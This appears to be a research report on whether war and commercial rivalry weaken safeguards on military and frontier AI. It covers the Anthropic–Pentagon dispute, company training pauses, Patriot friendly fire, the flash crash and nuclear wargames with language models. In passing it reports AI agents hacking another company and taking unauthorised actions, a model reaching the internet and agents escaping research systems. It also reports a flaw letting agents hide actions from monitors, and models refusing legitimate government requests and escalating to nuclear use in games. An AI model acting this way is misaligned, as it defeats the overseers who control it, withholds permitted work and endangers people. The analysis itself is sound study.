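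If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have no real connection to a militant group. Checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of work. An army in a hurry to find thousands of targets has an obvious motive to choose the shorter check, regardless of its rival's technology.

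The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders have no records of how long the reviews took, so they have to weigh the accounts of anonymous officers against an official denial.

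If the officers are right, this is the clearest case so far of a safeguard weakening after a threat increased. The same army had used the same tool more cautiously before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But the pressure came from the shock of the attack and the demand for targets, not from any danger of losing to a faster machine, since Hamas had no comparable AI.

### China's army at peace

China is not at war, so its forces show what an army does when the danger is still hypothetical. They call their adoption of AI "intelligentisation" and present it as the next stage after two earlier modernisation drives. Besides the aircraft in the Beijing parade, they have shown off a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones, which one soldier controlled in a state television broadcast in January 2026. A researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology said that an algorithm allowed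 the drones to plan their own routes when an enemy jammed them. Nobody has independently verified this claim, which is about planning routes, not choosing targets.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) also cites work on targeting. A dataset of Chinese origin, Zhousidun, is meant for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Its existence doesn't show that the Chinese navy has put such software in a weapon.

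China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very few. In 2018 its diplomats told the United Nations that they supported banning the use of these weapons, but not their development. Under their definition, a weapon must be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what its makers expected. A drone that an operator can recall would be exempt, even if it found and killed people by itself. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't cover drones. China has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09.

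Chinese military writers also have doubts about AI. In a 2024 study, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worrying about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether AI could be trusted in battle. Loss of command would also be a political problem, because the army answers to the Communist Party and a machine that acts without orders weakens the Party's control of the army. This probably makes Chinese commanders more cautious, but it could also make some of them prefer a machine to an officer whose loyalty they doubt.

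### A hypothesis about permissions

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* whether wars that are not between great powers could contribute to catastrophe. These include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They hypothesize that such wars make a great-power war more likely, make catastrophic terrorism more harmful, and increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI.

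The third hypothesis resembles the argument about fear. Delay is more dangerous in war, so leaders may deploy poorly aligned AI systems. A greater sense of threat also makes speed and autonomy seem more valuable. Leaders may then give the AI riskier permissions, such as access to secret data, the power to issue commands, or freedom to act without approval. Finally, the confusion of war makes faults harder to notice and correct. Kempkey and colleagues think the case for riskier permissions is strongest in fragile states during long wars, where AI might replace officials the government no longer has.

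They acknowledge that they have little evidence. They judge how likely each effect is for the first two hypotheses, but decline to do so for loss of control because it would give a false impression of precision. They accept that war could instead make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, and that alignment might not reduce performance. The argument about permissions holds only if conflict increases the sense of threat and that sense of threat leads to riskier permissions. They write that both claims "require empirical discipline in future work".

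The war in Ukraine can supply only some of that evidence, because Kempkey and colleagues are concerned with highly capable AI that might pursue hidden goals. Gupta and Reddie say that the models Ukraine runs on small computers like the Jetson Orin are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. A program that recognises trucks can't read secret messages or pursue hidden goals. An army that trusts such a program with the last 500 metres of a flight might still refuse to let an AI agent command a brigade.

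### Does greater danger mean weaker safeguards?

Countries in greater danger don't consistently have weaker safeguards. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, yet by most accounts its operators still usually choose the target. Russia is not at risk of conquest, but it sent drones it could not recall into a city. Israel was far stronger than Hamas when, according to the officers, it cut human review to a few seconds. Too little is public about China to include it in this comparison.

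Changes over time within a country fit the argument better. Ukraine relied on AI guidance far more in 2026 than in 2024, and Israel reportedly relaxed its checks within weeks of an attack. War seems to increase demand for autonomy, but the evidence that it weakens safeguards comes mainly from Gaza, where the facts are disputed, and from Russia, which may not have had strong safeguards to weaken.

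Other causes explain many of the same facts. Jamming explains last-mile guidance better than fear of a rival's AI does, because the software takes over when the radio fails. But it can't explain Lavender, which has no radio link to jam. A shortage of people could explain both Ukraine's drones and Israel's 20-second reviews, but it fits Russia less well because Russia has a larger army. Cheap parts help explain the timing. A Jetson costs little enough to destroy on every flight, so even an army with a mild interest in autonomy can afford to try it.

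Weak institutions are a less convincing explanation. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied the country, but its operators generally made the decision to attack themselves. Israel has military lawyers and an active supreme court, but the officers still described hasty reviews.

Who suffers from a mistake may matter more than any of these. Ukraine fights mostly on its own territory, so a drone that picks the wrong target may well kill Ukrainians. When Russian software makes an error over Zaporizhzhia, or an Israeli officer approves the wrong name in Gaza, the victims are usually people on the other side. This would explain why Ukraine, the country in the greatest danger, seems to have kept more human control than Russia or Israel. This explanation is a guess from three cases, and Ukraine's reported tests in Crimea, where many of its own citizens live, count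 somewhat against it.

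## Have AI companies weakened their safeguards?

AI companies have usage rules, which limit what customers may do with a model, for instance by forbidding its use in weapons. An army that buys a general-purpose model may therefore have to follow its supplier's rules as well as its own. The companies also have development rules, which limit their own work, for instance by restricting the training of a more capable model before they can control the current one. Military customers mainly push companies to loosen the usage rules, while competition with other AI companies mainly puts pressure on the development rules.

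### The two limits Anthropic kept

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks and that it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

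Anthropic had therefore made substantial concessions before it became known for refusing. If its account is right, this is a clear case of a company loosening its usage rules at a military customer's request, though it is hard to tell how much the dropped restrictions had mattered in practice.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Anthropic still refused to give up the last two limits, and on 27 February Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Military contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work.

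Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. As Transformer reported, Amodei said they might be critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. But he thought frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them yet, and said Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that endangered American troops and civilians. The company had reportedly entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms that obey voice commands. It did object to mass surveillance in principle, because it regards spying on Americans at that scale as a violation of their rights.

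### What if the model refuses?

The Pentagon also argued that a weapon running on Claude might be unreliable and fail to attack. Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain tasks, so officials feared that a model might mistake a legitimate order for a forbidden one and stop working in the middle of an operation. Anthropic, by contrast, worried that such a weapon would attack the wrong people.

There was some evidence for this. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Claude's restrictions had made it refuse some requests from government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January raid that captured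 the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but the disagreement may have been about a different operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals and that the government abandoned a more alarming claim, that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivering it.

Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported in April.

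The Pentagon had a fair point about unexpected refusals. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know what it will do, and a supplier's private rules make that harder. But an army can address this worry by testing the model on the tasks it cares about or buying a different one, without forbidding its contractors from using the original model. A model that misjudges which orders are forbidden may also misjudge which people are soldiers, so the Pentagon's evidence partly supports Anthropic's view that Claude was not ready to run a weapon.

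It is also unclear how much the limit on weapons would have restricted the Pentagon in 2026, when officials said that their AI did not select or strike targets by itself. The limit mattered more for what the Pentagon might want to do later, and for who would decide.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael later complained, in a television interview on 20 November quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. These restrictions are much wider than the two in Anthropic's petition. He may have meant the company's ordinary terms of service, or the two sides may never have agreed on what the last offer covered.

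### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued twice. The two cases went as follows:

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | In March a judge blocked the ban for the time being | In April three judges left the exclusion in force |
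| Main ruling | On 27 August the judge struck the designation down | On 25 September the court upheld it by 2 to 1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. According to Mondaq, the Washington court did not reject the Californian reasoning about the narrower law. The second law covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not fit an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

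The two courts reached opposite conclusions about motive from the same facts and record, so the wording does not explain the last row of the table. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

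The war with Iran probably helped the government's case in Washington. In April, the judges there refused to suspend the exclusion after weighing one company's financial loss against the danger of interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Courts often defer to the military in wartime, and in this case that deference left a supplier's safeguard with less protection.

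Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court appears not to have answered by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but contractors may use Claude in work for other customers.

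Anthropic kept both limits, so the dispute did not weaken them. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, a record for such a sale. A start-up that depended on one Pentagon contract could not afford to refuse, and Henderson warned that contractors must now "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label. If the ruling weakens safeguards, it will probably do so at companies that give in privately.

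### OpenAI takes the contract

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI had once forbidden all "military and warfare" uses of its models, but The Intercept reported in January 2024 that the company had deleted the phrase from its usage policies.

OpenAI said its new contract with the Pentagon also had limits, which on paper look like Anthropic's. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. OpenAI said it would enforce the weapons limit by keeping its models in data centres. An autonomous weapon has to carry its software with it because an enemy can cut its link to the cloud, so a model that never leaves the data centre can't make the decision to fire.

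This is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon's software may run in several places. A large model in a data centre could study surveillance footage, draw up a list of targets and send it to drones whose own cheap chips handle the final approach. Transformer cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic had rejected the distinction between cloud and weapon for a similar reason.

The limit on high-stakes decisions applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon was due to revise it. OpenAI had in effect promised to follow the Pentagon's own rules, so if the Pentagon relaxes them, it also relaxes the limit in the contract. OpenAI also said it would run classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that these could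 not detect whether anyone had reviewed an attack, and could not block a use that the government considered legal.

Outsiders can't be sure how much of this criticism is right without seeing the full contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have agreed with part of it, since he reportedly told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of the technology.

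Military demand was the main cause here, but commercial rivalry made it more effective. In the race models, a competitor that is careful when others aren't loses the prize to one of them. Similarly, Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks to companies that accepted the terms. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI did not have to remove a safeguard to win this contract. It accepted a looser version of a limit that Anthropic had insisted on, and it might not have announced any limit if Anthropic hadn't refused the terms.

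### Google's pledge and Anthropic's promise

Google and Anthropic have also each withdrawn an earlier promise. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles in a company blog post, *Responsible AI* (2025). They described a global competition for leadership in AI, said that democracies should lead it, and wanted companies and governments to work together on AI that supports national security.

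Google linked dropping its pledge to rivalry between states, which few companies have done so openly. But it also had a commercial reason, because other technology firms were selling AI to the armed forces and the pledge kept Google out of part of that market. Patriotism is the more attractive reason to give in public. Deleting the pledge allows Google to build weapons, but is not evidence that it has built any.

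Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026, three days before the break with the Pentagon. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and everyone ends up less safe. It promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

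This is the best example of commercial rivalry weakening a development rule, because Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic had adopted roughly that rule as policy. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but any company can believe it is one of the careful ones and make the same argument.

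In the same week, Anthropic loosened one rule because of its competitors and lost its largest military customer for refusing to loosen another. A company's general attitude to safety can't explain both decisions. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had more to lose in the first case. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing some business, whereas it thought that pausing while its competitors continued could mean losing its place among the leading developers.

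### Five delays

The promise to pause was gone by the spring, but from the summer onwards OpenAI and Anthropic held back work several times:

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Its agents had hacked another company, and its next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
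| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks of some training on unreleased models | Its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests |
| OpenAI, from about 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour |
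| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first |

(Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and the company rewards success.)

Some work continued at both companies. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted its largest run on 28 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, of the two companies, "neither is stopping".

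Still, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set conditions before it could return to product work. Nobody ordered the companies to take these measures, and neither had a promise that the other would wait.

None of these delays would be expected in a simple race to the bottom, but one of the models allows for them. In Han and colleagues' simulation, developers stay careful without regulation if the risk of a ruinous setback is high enough. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations. By August that risk was no longer hypothetical. The incidents may have removed the advantage of being careless, at least for a few weeks.

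If that is right, companies will protect themselves best against accidents they notice and are held responsible for. The explanation also assumes that the accidents are survivable, because a company can't learn to be careful from one that ends the AI race.

OpenAI's September pause led to real security work. The company used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways out. It resumed training after 11 days with tighter limits on internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders can't fully confirm the repairs. In an earlier review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security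 overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The shelved model is stronger evidence than the short pauses, because a company earns nothing from a finished product until it is released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had to balance the model's capabilities against its unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI had only begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell.

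### How long is six weeks?

Anthropic's second delay is the hardest to explain with the argument. Amodei said no incident had caused it, so fear of another embarrassment is at most an indirect reason. The delay also came nine months after the company had stopped promising to pause when it lacked a clear lead. Amodei thought American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

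On those figures, six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. That is a real sacrifice if the delay sets progress back six full weeks, but the setback is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing at Anthropic, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

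METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. A company can therefore progress more slowly than it planned and still leave its safety researchers less time per advance than they had the year before.

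Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and the company says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which makes them easier to drop, although Anthropic also dropped a promise in February.

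Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders do not always punish a company for going slower.

Amodei thinks rivalry can improve safeguards as well as weaken them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the same practice. This is plausible because a small number of researchers can choose where to work, and many of them care about safety. But he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there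 encourages its rivals to build more capable models faster as well as to copy its precautions. He thinks even the best safety practices on offer are still far from good enough.

### Who will slow down first?

AI companies have increasingly said they want to slow down together. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules for AI, and a day later Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

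The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, rather than asking anyone to slow down immediately. Their reason was that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is first-hand evidence that people in the industry, including some who decide what to train, feel that pressure. It doesn't show which safeguards the pressure has removed.

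On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had become drastically faster since the summer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November Amodei called for legislation, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

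Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It also reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

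The appeals may be self-interested. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies, although Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier developers. Wanting to benefit from a law would not explain why Anthropic delayed its own model before any law existed, unless the delay was partly meant to make the appeal convincing.

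International rivalry still limits how far the companies will slow down for safety. Amodei rejects a complete halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is willing to give up some of the lead over China for safety, but not all of it, so he could accept only shorter pauses if a Chinese developer moved faster.

Google has endorsed slowing down in principle but has not announced a comparable delay. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest, released on 18 November, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Anthropic will therefore learn how much it loses by waiting while a rival continues to release models. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on security by January.

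## What harm follows when autonomy is fielded too early?

Accidents with automated systems support the argument only if a better safeguard would have prevented them and haste or rivalry explains why that safeguard was missing. Few accidents have good evidence on both points. Official investigators studied the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 and the stock market crash of May 2010, and OpenAI and outside researchers studied the AI agents that broke into another company in July 2026. The only evidence about language models in nuclear crises comes from games.

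### What the Patriot crews saw

The computer in a Patriot battery tracks the objects its radar detects, classifies them by how they fly, and shows the crew a symbol for each one. It can fire automatically or leave the launch to the crew.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

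Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on the radar.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found several problems. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than on those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and the crew had not noticed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have given them. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

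The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but used the word to mean that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters. A person still decided to launch, but he had little to go on except a symbol produced by the computer he was supposed to check. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name had much the same problem.

The crew's training made this worse. The Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they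 needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising automation takes expertise that routine drills don't provide.

### One mistake in a million

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. American and allied batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

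But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. With some 60 batteries in the field, the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were 2 million and the system made a fatal mistake once in a million, it would on average shoot down two friendly aircraft, the number that Patriot shot down. A trial with 10,000 friendly aircraft would have had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Even an army that delayed fielding to run such a trial might have missed the fault, though it could have searched for it deliberately by flying aircraft with broken transponders towards a battery.

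The problems with Patriot's identification system look like the result of years of neglect, and the board did not blame them on haste. Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, and the identification system's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" because it had shown up in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The closest thing to haste was putting a battery into operation before its communications equipment arrived, although a country that expects missile attacks may reasonably prefer a poorly connected battery to none.

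Fear helped shape the design. The board wrote that operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. In Iraq they faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. A careful developer would probably still have automated Patriot, but could have tightened the criteria for a war against Iraq, repaired the identification system and trained crews to question what the screen showed. The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. The deaths are good evidence that better safeguards would have prevented harm, but they do little to show that a race removed those safeguards.

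### How two fast systems escalate

The F-16 and the Patriot battery each treated the other's defensive behaviour as a threat. The exchange ended after the pilot fired once, but an exchange between two automatic systems could continue.

Suppose each side's system answers the other's last move with a response 10 per cent stronger. An alternative pair is programmed to respond 10 per cent more weakly. Both exchanges start with a false alarm of size 1:

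| Number of responses | Each 10% weaker | Each 10% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

Whether the exchange grows or dies away depends on the strength of the responses, but people can intervene only if it is slow enough. Fifty responses take about seven weeks at one a day, and less than a minute at one a second.

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010, known as the flash crash, shows a similar process in real machines. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the official report by the two American market regulators. It describes this sequence:

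1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. At 2:41 they began to sell what they had accumulated.
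3. With too few other buyers, their computers passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had not absorbed its earlier orders.
5. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The last 1.7 per cent went in 15 seconds.
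6. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and soon began to recover.

In the fourth step, trading volume fed back into the program's sales target. Under the 9 per cent rule, the target rose by 90 for every 1,000 contracts traded, even if traders were only passing them among themselves. High-frequency traders handled nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, enough to raise the target by about 12,600.

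The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every transaction in these contracts to compare the crash with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Each firm could have tested its own program thoroughly and still missed the danger, because it came from how the programs interacted. Armies face a harder version of this problem, since an enemy won't give them its software to test against.

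The investor could easily have been more careful. In an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it sold that many in 20 minutes. The official summary doesn't explain why the investor changed its method, so haste is only a guess. Competition more clearly affected how the market responded. High-frequency traders profit by acting before slower firms, so a single cautious trader couldn't have slowed the others down. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by acting first.

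The pauses had mixed effects. The exchange paused trading for everyone at once, which gave buyers time to return. But at many firms that traded individual shares, programs paused separately when prices moved too far. Some of these firms then withdrew from the market, and a few shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. Others switched to manual trading, which was of limited use while the market still moved at machine speed. Volume had risen nearly tenfold, so these firms could follow only some of their shares.

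That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, whereas no one can cancel a missile strike. But soldiers also have reasons to hold fire that don't apply to traders deciding whether to sell, and a government can set its defences to shoot down missiles without striking back. The crash shows that fast systems can escalate even when no one wants them to, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a "flash war" is.

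### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models might add to this danger if governments let them choose between options in a crisis, or if leaders relied heavily on their advice. Researchers have tested this by having models play a government in a wargame.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, eight copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The games started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis at all. Each of the five models tested played ten games from each starting point, for a total of 150.

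All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the game started peacefully. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its behavior is some evidence that this training matters as a safeguard, although no sensible army would choose that version. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

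The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have behaved better. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the two by having more than a hundred national security experts play a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China, then asking models to simulate the players. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

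The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether Lamparth and colleagues asked them for a team's decision directly or had them write out the team's discussion first. The simulated players hardly argued, and telling the models about the players' backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the differences between people. If a staff officer used such a model to predict what Chinese leaders would do, the prediction might therefore depend more on how the question was worded than on the leaders themselves.

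Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model could signal one intention and then act on another, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

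At least one side used a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked further escalation more often than they made an opponent back down. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The deadline result is the most relevant to the argument about speed, but it comes from only a few games.

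The 95 per cent figure doesn't show that a model is more willing to use nuclear weapons than a general would be under the same rules, because no people played Payne's game. The percentage also depends on the crises and choices that Payne wrote. The models had learned from a great deal of fiction and theory about nuclear crises, and they could imitate it without killing anyone. Real leaders have advisers who can object and officers who can refuse an order. After Xi and Biden's agreement on nuclear weapons, a model that launches them by itself is also far from current policy. An AI adviser that often recommends escalation is a more realistic worry.

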